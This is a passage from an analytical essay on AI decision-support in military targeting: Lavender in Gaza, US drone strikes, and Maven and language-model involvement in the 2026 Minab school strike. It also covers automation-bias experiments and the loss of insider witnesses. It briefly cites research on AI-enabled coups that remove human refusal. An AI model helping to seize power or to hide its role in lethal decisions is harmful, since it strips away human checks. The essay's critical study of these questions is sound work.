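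None of these percentages measures Lavender's accuracy. A correctly marked man could die with ten relatives, and ground troops or artillery killed many people whom no software had marked. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses ACLED data on the offensive that began in March 2025. Abraham's sources say the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets long before then, so Lavender probably doesn't explain most of those deaths.

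However, the database could provide an independent check on Lavender, because +972's sources said the names in the database came from documents captured from Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army has not published a comparison between those names and the people Lavender marked in October 2023.

### American strikes and their official counts

In July 2016, the US government published its first overall estimate of civilian deaths from counterterrorism strikes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit that compiled press reports and did its own fieldwork, put civilian deaths over the same period at 380 to 801, six to seven times as many.

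Officials argued they had intelligence that outside groups lacked. But they did not list individual strikes or break the totals down by country, so nobody could tell which deaths accounted for the difference. They also denied that the government automatically counted every military-age man near a target as a combatant. This contradicts the rule the Drone Papers source described, although his main example, the Haymaker campaign, took place in Afghanistan, which the official count left out.

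Individual cases provide a better test. Azmat Khan, a reporter for the New York Times, used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and visited many of the sites. In July 2016, for example, US special forces bombed what they took to be Islamic State positions near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among them. In the investigation, published in December 2021, the Times found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers.

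Tokhar confirms that American forces could record dead villagers as enemies and leave the mistake largely uncorrected for years. This makes the source's general complaint about the military's casualty counts much more credible. It doesn't confirm his estimates for Afghanistan, because Tokhar was part of a different campaign from those in the Drone Papers, one that used far more conventional bombing.

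Reporters disproved another official account within weeks. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard. The Pentagon said it had prevented an Islamic State attack. New York Times journalists interviewed relatives and colleagues of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. They also examined security-camera footage from his office, which showed him loading containers of water that the military had apparently taken for explosives. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, including seven children.

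The journalists could establish who Ahmadi was and what he had carried, but the explanation for the mistake came from inside the military. An Air Force inspector general blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief. Drone operators had followed the car for about eight hours, but the people watching Ahmadi already suspected him and read his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. This is a reason to doubt that Israeli officers would have caught most of Lavender's errors simply by spending more than 20 seconds on each name.

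### Where the main claims stand

The table marks a claim "confirmed" if evidence from sources other than the original witnesses settles it, and "partly supported" if that evidence makes it more likely but leaves an important part unresolved. It marks a claim "disputed" if substantial evidence or direct denials contradict it, and "untested" if there is no useful outside check.

| Claim | Status | Main outside evidence |
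|---|---|---|
| The army had software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants | Confirmed, for 2021 | Colonel Yoav's lecture |
| Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score | Disputed | Yoav described a similar method, but the army calls Lavender a database |
| The army struck targets much faster than in earlier Gaza wars | Confirmed | The army's own counts |
| Software found most of those targets | Untested | The army's figures are inconsistent and don't define "target" |
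| Some units accepted a Lavender listing as proof | Partly supported | Three officers told the Times, but practice varied and the army denies it was policy |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | Untested | None |
| Lavender was wrong about one person in ten | Untested | None |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives to kill a junior militant | Partly supported | An order the Times checked with officers, though the army disputes its meaning |
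| Commanders approved strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians | Disputed | Four officers told the Times, but a senior officer said the limits reached only a few dozen |
| The army approved a single strike expected to kill about 500 civilians | Disputed | The Times found a daily limit of 500 for all strikes together |
| Israeli strikes killed many families in their homes | Confirmed | Airwars' records of names and locations |
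| Targets were often absent when the bomb fell | Partly supported | The money changer's case, with no overall rate |
| At least 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians | Disputed | The army's later estimate implies about 65 per cent |
| US forces recorded some dead civilians as enemies | Confirmed | Tokhar |
| US forces presumed that unidentified men were enemies | Disputed | An official denial in 2016, though it did not cover Afghanistan |
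| Official US counts missed many civilian deaths | Partly supported | Higher independent counts and the findings at Tokhar |
| US strikes often killed the wrong person because of faulty phone data | Untested | Tokhar and Kabul show mistaken identity, but not from phone data |

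## Experiments on people who review a machine's recommendations

The Israeli army has not published how often its officers rejected a name that Lavender had marked. Psychologists have run experiments on a similar arrangement, in which a machine gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Because the psychologists know the right answer, they can measure automation bias directly. They also look for the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

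### Simulated drone strikes with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students to identify targets for simulated drone strikes. The researchers first showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, the students watched eight aerial images flash past, each for about two thirds of a second. Half the images carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

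The robot warned the students that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, regardless of which answer was right. When it disagreed, they reversed their first answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their answers were right.

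The researchers repeated the experiment online with 423 adults, who reversed their judgement in 67.3 per cent of disagreements. Their accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent. Some saw the machine's opinion only as text in a box, which is closer to what an officer would see. They reversed their judgement almost as often (65.1 per cent) as those who interacted with a talking humanoid (67.9 per cent).

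The participants did use some judgement. They were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Students who kept their answer against the robot's advice had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in. Those who gave in were no surer afterwards, averaging 48. When the robot happened to agree with students, their confidence rose by 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

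The high reversal rates partly reflect the design. The researchers adjusted the task so that people would be uncertain but not completely lost, and never told participants whether an answer was right. The online participants also thought the machine was better at the task, rating it 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. Deferring to a better judge is reasonable, but they had no good evidence that the machine was better.

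### Friend or foe in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the US, the UK, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

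They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than the rate for the simulated drone strikes, at least partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser would have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably gave way in a little under half of disagreements. The figure also includes changes for both better and worse, so it measures the adviser's influence and not automation bias alone.

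The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after an AI's advice most often. They did so in 25 per cent of rounds, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

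These differences are modest, and the sample included few real experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer after an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round right.

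### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

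This is the best direct evidence that military training might protect against automation bias. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are only two options. The researchers adjusted for this as well, but they acknowledge that they can't show training caused the difference in bias. The cadets were students who had never reviewed real targets.

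Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. The description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate. In Gaza, the officers had a similar assurance in the army's finding that Lavender was right nine times in ten, but they had no way to check it.

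Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably weak evidence of distrust, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if someone switched to it. A cadet who was right from the start therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice. The researchers recorded 229 rejections of correct advice by cadets in 516 rounds, but the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds. Read literally, this would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which makes sense only if most of them already had the right answer.

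There is less evidence on experienced officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. But their answers can't show how they would treat an actual recommendation from a machine.

### Time pressure, expertise and explanations

Hurrying people makes them rely on a machine somewhat more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 adults saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether both photographs were of the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 17.7 per cent of cases when they had 2 seconds to look, and in 14.8 per cent when they had 10.

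The participants knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, so they would have done better by copying it every time. They overruled many of its correct answers and still accepted many of its mistakes. When the system was wrong, their accuracy was 44 per cent lower than their unaided accuracy in the 2-second rounds and 31 per cent lower in the 10-second rounds. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, perhaps because the system made only two mistakes at each speed.

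Professional expertise helps people catch a machine's errors, but how much it helps varies widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

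In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, automation bias among pathologists was only about 7 per cent, although they too relied on the AI more under time pressure. They were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was correct. The ten correct suggestions the radiologists received may explain part of the difference. That explanation fits B.'s account of reviewers who relaxed their checks as they came to trust Lavender.

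A wider review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), supports the view that experts are less susceptible to automation bias. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs.

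Two possible remedies have had limited success. One is to have the machine explain its recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on an AI more, largely when it was wrong, without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

The other is to warn people that the machine makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People without AI misjudged 4 per cent of these samples. With AI, the error rate was 35 per cent for people who had not been warned and 32 per cent for those who had. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rates were 24 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it.

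### What carries over to strike rooms

The volunteers could ignore the machine without answering to anyone, unlike officers whose superiors expected them to follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures tell its staff to trust an algorithm too much, the cause is a decision by the organisation and not the operator's automation bias. An officer could suspect that a name was wrong and still approve it. The cadets' low error rate is therefore little reassurance about a unit with such instructions. (In a footnote, the same researchers say that reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, citing a Washington Post article, but their experiment can't test this.)

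It is harder to tell how real stakes would change the results. An officer who knows that a mistake could kill a family might check more carefully than a student in a simulation, but one who has just lost friends in an attack might worry more about letting a militant escape.

Volunteers in the drone, aircraft and face experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Lavender's reviewers, by contrast, started with a name the software had already marked, so they had no earlier judgement to defend. This could have made them more likely than the volunteers to defer to the machine.

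The experiments on aircraft and faces also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In a strike room, wrongly rejecting a name leaves a militant alive, at least for now, while wrongly approving one may kill a civilian and his relatives. A reviewer who made the list less accurate could still save civilian lives if most of his mistakes were rejections. The poor results of people working with the face recognition system therefore don't show that human review of targets is useless.

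The biggest difference is in the evidence available. A picture of an aircraft or a face usually contains enough information to catch the machine's mistake, but a man's voice doesn't reveal whether he belongs to Hamas's military wing. If B. described the 20-second check accurately, even an officer with no automation bias would have missed most of the men Lavender wrongly marked.

### Poor judges as good witnesses

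A reviewer who defers to a machine contributes little to the decision about any one target, but may still know how the process ran, including what happened when somebody rejected a name. If he approved 500 names without opening a file, he can report that nobody made him open the files, though he can't say whether those 500 people were militants.

Research on memory suggests a similar division. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* gives the example of an undercover agent who witnesses several surveillance missions. The missions differ in time, place and outcome, but follow the same pattern of preparation, instructions, surveillance and reporting. According to *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum*, how similar such events are could be crucial to how specifically a witness can describe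 one of them. An officer who checked dozens of names a day would probably remember the routine much better than any single name, unless something unusual happened.

People may be less reliable when explaining why they made a decision. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an invented wartime choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

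Yet no more than 8 per cent of the cadets' written explanations at either stage said they were simply following the adviser. Most gave moral reasons, such as reducing the number of deaths or protecting the innocent. Some cadets may really have been persuaded, and because every group received advice, it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway. But the result suggests that a reviewer who sincerely says he weighed every case independently could still underestimate the machine's influence.

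B. admitted the reverse when he called himself a "stamp of approval". Regret might lead an officer to understate his contribution. But B. also described things he could observe directly, such as how long he spent on a name and what he listened for, and those descriptions depend less on how well he understood his own motives.

People who defer to a machine are particularly poor witnesses to its accuracy. The participants Holbrook and colleagues tested could have described each step of the simulated strikes correctly, but after 12 rounds of random advice, they rated the machine's intelligence at about 4 out of 5. The Israeli officers' impression that Lavender was usually right deserves similar caution, especially since they often didn't learn whom a strike had killed.

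## Does public knowledge depend on people taking part?

People who defer to a machine may judge targets badly and still describe the process well. If software takes over their work, the public could lose those descriptions. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The public learned how targeting works mainly from insiders.
2. They were insiders because the kill chain needed people to do the work.
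3. Automation removes many of those people.
4. Nothing else would supply the same information.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove a check on people who want to seize power. Until now they have needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people may refuse. AI could do their work instead. The report is mainly about refusal, but its reasoning also applies to testimony, because someone who obeys an order can still describe it afterwards. Testimony usually comes too late for the people already killed, but one soldier's account can reveal how a bombing campaign works, even though that soldier's refusal would rarely have stopped it.

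The argument matters even if an army removes only some of the people involved. Suppose each person who knows about a practice independently has a 1 per cent chance of ever describing it publicly. If 500 people know, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one speaks and a 96 per cent chance that at least two do. If only 20 people know, those chances fall to 18 per cent and less than 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real insiders influence each other, but the example suggests that cutting staff reduces the chance of a second witness more than the chance of a first. That matters for claims such as B.'s figure of 20 seconds per name, which still has no second witness.

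### Who supplied the main facts

One way to test the argument is to imagine that software had approved every target, but commanders, builders and people cleared to read the files had kept their roles. The table gives a rough judgement of which facts would still have come out. Its last four rows concern a Microsoft cloud service and two American strikes, described in the rest of this section.

| Disclosed fact | Who supplied it | Would it have come out without reviewers? |
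|---|---|---|
| The approval route and 60-day limit for US strikes in Yemen and Somalia | Cleared reader | Probably |
| Most of the dead in Haymaker's airstrikes were not the intended targets | Cleared reader | Probably, if someone still compiled the counts |
| SKYNET's method and measured error rates | Cleared reader, from builders' slides | Yes |
| US forces struck phones without always knowing who held them | Drone operator | Doubtful |
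| The Gospel produced up to 100 targets a day | Official | Yes |
| Israeli software ranked suspects and staff set a threshold | Builder, in a public talk | Yes |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Reviewers | Possibly, from a builder |
| Lavender's training examples included civil defence workers | Officer who had worked with the builders | Probably |
| Officers checked only that junior targets were male | Reviewers | No |
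| Officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives for a junior militant | Reviewers, then officers who knew the order | Possibly, from the order |
| Targets were sometimes absent when the bomb fell | Reviewers | In some cases, from survivors |
| Israeli strikes killed many families at home | Outsiders | Yes |
| Unit 8200 stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud | Company documents and insiders | Yes |
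| Officers used the stored calls to plan airstrikes | Israeli intelligence sources | Uncertain |
| US software spotted a vehicle in Syria that a helicopter then attacked | A journalist's book | Uncertain |
| US commanders bypassed warnings about old data before bombing a school | People familiar with the investigation | Possibly, from records |

Insiders supplied nearly everything in the table, but many of them were not reviewers. Officials and builders disclosed some important facts, usually to promote the technology. Reviewers mostly added details about daily practice, such as which checks they skipped and what their superiors said when targets ran low.

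Some of those facts would not have existed without reviewers. If an army let software approve targets, there would be no 20-second check to expose. The public would instead need to know what rule the software applied, and the people who built it could explain that better than an officer. The argument is therefore strongest for partial automation, in which a few people supervise a fast system. Their conduct still affects who dies, but fewer people are there to describe it.

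### People who could read the files

Hale is the hardest case for the argument that public knowledge depends on people taking part. If he was the source of the Drone Papers, he exposed campaigns in Yemen and Somalia in which he probably had no role. He could have copied those files even if software had made every decision they recorded.

But he had access because US defence agencies and their contractors needed analysts, and agencies with fewer analysts would presumably give fewer people security clearances. The documents also drew on what participants knew. For example, the Pentagon's study team interviewed task force staff. Organisations write slides partly to brief their own staff, so a more automated organisation might have fewer slides to leak.

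Taking part also gave Hale a motive to leak. The Intercept reported that he told the court at his sentencing, referring to his own work in Afghanistan, "I stole something that was never mine to take — precious human life." Someone who had only read about the strikes might have felt less responsible for them. But this kind of guilt isn't necessary for leaking, since Snowden also leaked and nobody has reported that he helped carry out strikes.

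Without automating anything, governments can also reduce the number of people who read their military plans. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report by Cohen from the summer of 2026, quotes sources who said the Pentagon increasingly used special classification powers to restrict basic planning details about the Iran war. The armed services had previously shared such details widely.

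### Builders and the Microsoft case

Software needs people to build and maintain it, and they can become witnesses too. The best example is *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

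They described how Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sariel, then the unit's commander, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both organisations then worked together on a separate area within Azure. Previously the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Sources said the new goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

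The documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

The documents showed the storage and its commercial value to Microsoft, but apparently not the project's ultimate purpose. The connection to killing came from three Israeli intelligence sources, who said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to monitor civilians. One intelligence source found that hard to believe of managers at its Israeli subsidiary, who knew that the unit had run out of space for audio files. But even if those managers guessed that the files were intercepted calls, they would not necessarily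 have known about a particular strike.

The disclosure had an unusually quick effect. On 15 August 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reproduces a Guardian report of 25 September that the company had cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its technology as a direct result of the investigation. According to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data on Azure. The army had said after publication that Microsoft was not storing or processing data with it and never had. Organisations with their own records have rarely contradicted the army's denials about Gaza so directly.

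Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups disapproved of both the company's earlier conduct and its limited response, and called on it to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses. Still, the case is a strong objection to the idea that only reviewers can expose a targeting system. But the company had customers, investors and employees outside the army who could put pressure on it. An army that built and hosted its own software would have fewer people in a position to do that.

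The SKYNET builders' slides became public, but no user has explained them, so the public knows the program's method and its error rates in tests but not whether a high score ever contributed to a strike. Officers have described how they used Lavender's lists, but the features and weights behind its scores remain secret. Builders could supply some of what reviewers know, but probably least about what happened after the software produced a name.

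### What survivors cannot see

Relatives, local journalists and investigators will still find many of the dead no matter how much of the targeting process armies automate, but they rarely learn what role software played. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home nearby when helicopters attacked them. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

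Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR about the attack that same year. He could not have known that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance with AI, had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. That became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The commander on the ground ordered the attack, so the software did not decide it alone. But for about seven years, nobody outside the programme could have asked why the software had flagged the car or what the commander knew about the detection.

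Manson also spoke to insiders, including Colin Carroll, who had led Maven's integration into military operations. Shabibi uses Manson's account to date the software's arrival in Somalia to December 2017 and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified. Without such figures, outsiders can compare civilian deaths before and after the software arrived, but they can't tell whether it caused any change.

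A death toll can't show how many civilian deaths officers were allowed to accept. Ten deaths in a house are consistent with a limit of 20 that officers applied correctly, a limit of five that they ignored, or an estimate that nobody was home. Survivors can often show that an official account is false, but finding out which of these explanations is right requires the order, the estimate or a witness who saw them.

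### Insiders on American targeting since 2025

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest recent test. American officials openly acknowledged using AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that Palantir runs on Maven data, helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

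Officials were much less open about one of those targets. On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a role, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred the question to US Central Command, which declined to comment. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon the same question in a letter of 12 March.

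Outsiders established a lot without official help. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, but many details remained unknown four months later. None of this evidence could explain why the school was on the target list.

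Insiders supplied most of the explanation, in stages. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), two officials had disclosed by 11 March the military's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike, which contradicted President Trump's public claims. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources attributed the mistake to people. The article notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images.

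More detail came out over the summer. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that commanders had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people who needed it.

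EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what Bloomberg's sources had said by October about Maven's part in the attack. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg didn't report that Maven had ordered the attack.

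These accounts are reasonably consistent. Software can recommend a target because of a bad record, and people can approve it after ignoring a warning, so blaming only the humans or only the AI leaves out part of the failure. The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Someone who had operated the combined system could probably clarify Claude's role.

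Insiders have therefore described AI-assisted American targeting, but they mostly seem to have been describing other people's decisions, as people with clearance to read the records do. CNN's sources were familiar with the investigation, and Bloomberg's were involved in the internal review. No reviewer is publicly known to have described a day of approving Maven's recommendations, as B. described checking Lavender's.

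The public has learned more about lost safeguards than about software from insider accounts of 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff described the Trump administration's decisions to lower the level of authority needed for lethal force, broaden the categories of targets and dismiss inspectors general. The Pentagon also dissolved a programme that had required deeper analysis of risks to civilians before attacks. According to Bloomberg, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts.

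### Logs, and who controls them

A log could be much better evidence than a witness on some questions. It could store every score, threshold and estimate, along with the times when each officer opened and approved a file. For Lavender, it would show whether most checks lasted 20 seconds and how often officers rejected a name. If a commander lowered the threshold because too few targets were available, the log could record the change and the commander's account of it, while B. could only remember that it happened.

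Logs also have gaps, because they contain only what their designers chose to record. One person might tell another to "trust the system" in a conversation that no one logs. A fully automated process would involve fewer such conversations, but someone would still choose its goals and limits, perhaps in a meeting with no minutes. Even so, a complete log and the relevant orders would probably be better evidence of how often a practice occurred than 24 interviews.

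The more serious difficulty is that the institution under suspicion usually holds the log. In the Minab case, a US official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school had been hit. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command "locked down" the results and let only a handful of officers see them, according to Cohen's sources. A general submitted a version of the investigation in April, but O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

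An institution can also avoid creating a record. US forces normally assess a strike in three phases, and the third is a detailed review of all the relevant intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. Cohen's sources connected this to an embarrassing leak a year earlier of an agency assessment that contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Another US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. Cohen's sources disputed this, saying both could have gone ahead at once.

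Companies can hide records as well. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's storage of the Palestinian calls, alleging that the company obscured evidence of illegal processing. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why a log is most useful when someone outside the organisation can get a copy before a dispute begins.

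Minab also shows the limits of records before a strike. Neither the 2019 note nor the software's warnings saved the school. The public learned about them only after people described them to reporters, so in that case, at least, public knowledge of the records depended on witnesses.

### Late witnesses and nominal reviewers

The case for keeping human witnesses can overstate how often they speak out. Most people who took part in these campaigns have not spoken publicly. The bombing of Gaza must have involved far more staff than the 25 or so targeting officers who spoke to the New York Times. The others' silence doesn't mean they approved, since they may have feared prosecution, seen nothing they considered wrong, or never met a reporter they trusted.

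Those who spoke often did so late. The Drone Papers appeared more than two and a half years after the period the Haymaker figures cover. Abraham's report on Lavender came out over five months after the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. By then, according to his sources, the mass targeting of junior militants at home had ended. Abraham and Szor say that some of the soldiers in *NAZA* agreed to talk only after months of deliberation. Exceptions include the first report on the Gospel, published while the heaviest bombing was still recent, and the disclosure that led to Unit 8200 losing its access to Azure within two months.

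A reviewer who has little real role may also do harm by making a process look more careful than it is. An army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike, even if that person had 20 seconds and no file. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review targets.

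If people approve targets without really reviewing them, their approval gives the public a misleading assurance immediately, and the honest account they might give years later doesn't make up for that. Keeping people in the process only so that they might confess would also mean asking them to share responsibility for killings they can't properly judge. A reviewer with time to open the file and authority to reject it would be a better safeguard and would later know more about the target.

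Testimony also doesn't have to come from people who approve strikes. Inspectors or civilian-harm specialists could observe the process, sample its decisions and report to someone outside the chain of command. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Using such observers is probably the best answer to the original argument, since automation need not remove them. But governments still can. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that top commanders unanimously opposed cutting the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

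After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares satellite images might well have detected the wall around the school. But if it replaces analysts who do the same checks, fewer people will be able to say when commanders ignored the result.

### Rules on records and disclosure

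Existing rules are only a limited substitute for witnesses. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for autonomous weapons to use technology and data that the Pentagon's own personnel can audit and explain. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched the same year, covers military AI more broadly but isn't legally binding. It calls for documentation that governments' own defence staff can audit. Neither text gives journalists or victims a right to see the records.

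The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, though this requirement has not yet taken effect. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may impose stricter record-keeping duties on a company's AI system for screening job applicants than on an army's system for ranking suspected militants.

A new treaty could change this, but not soon. On 4 September 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2026). At a review conference in Geneva in November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The 128 countries involved will keep talking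 until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender or Maven.

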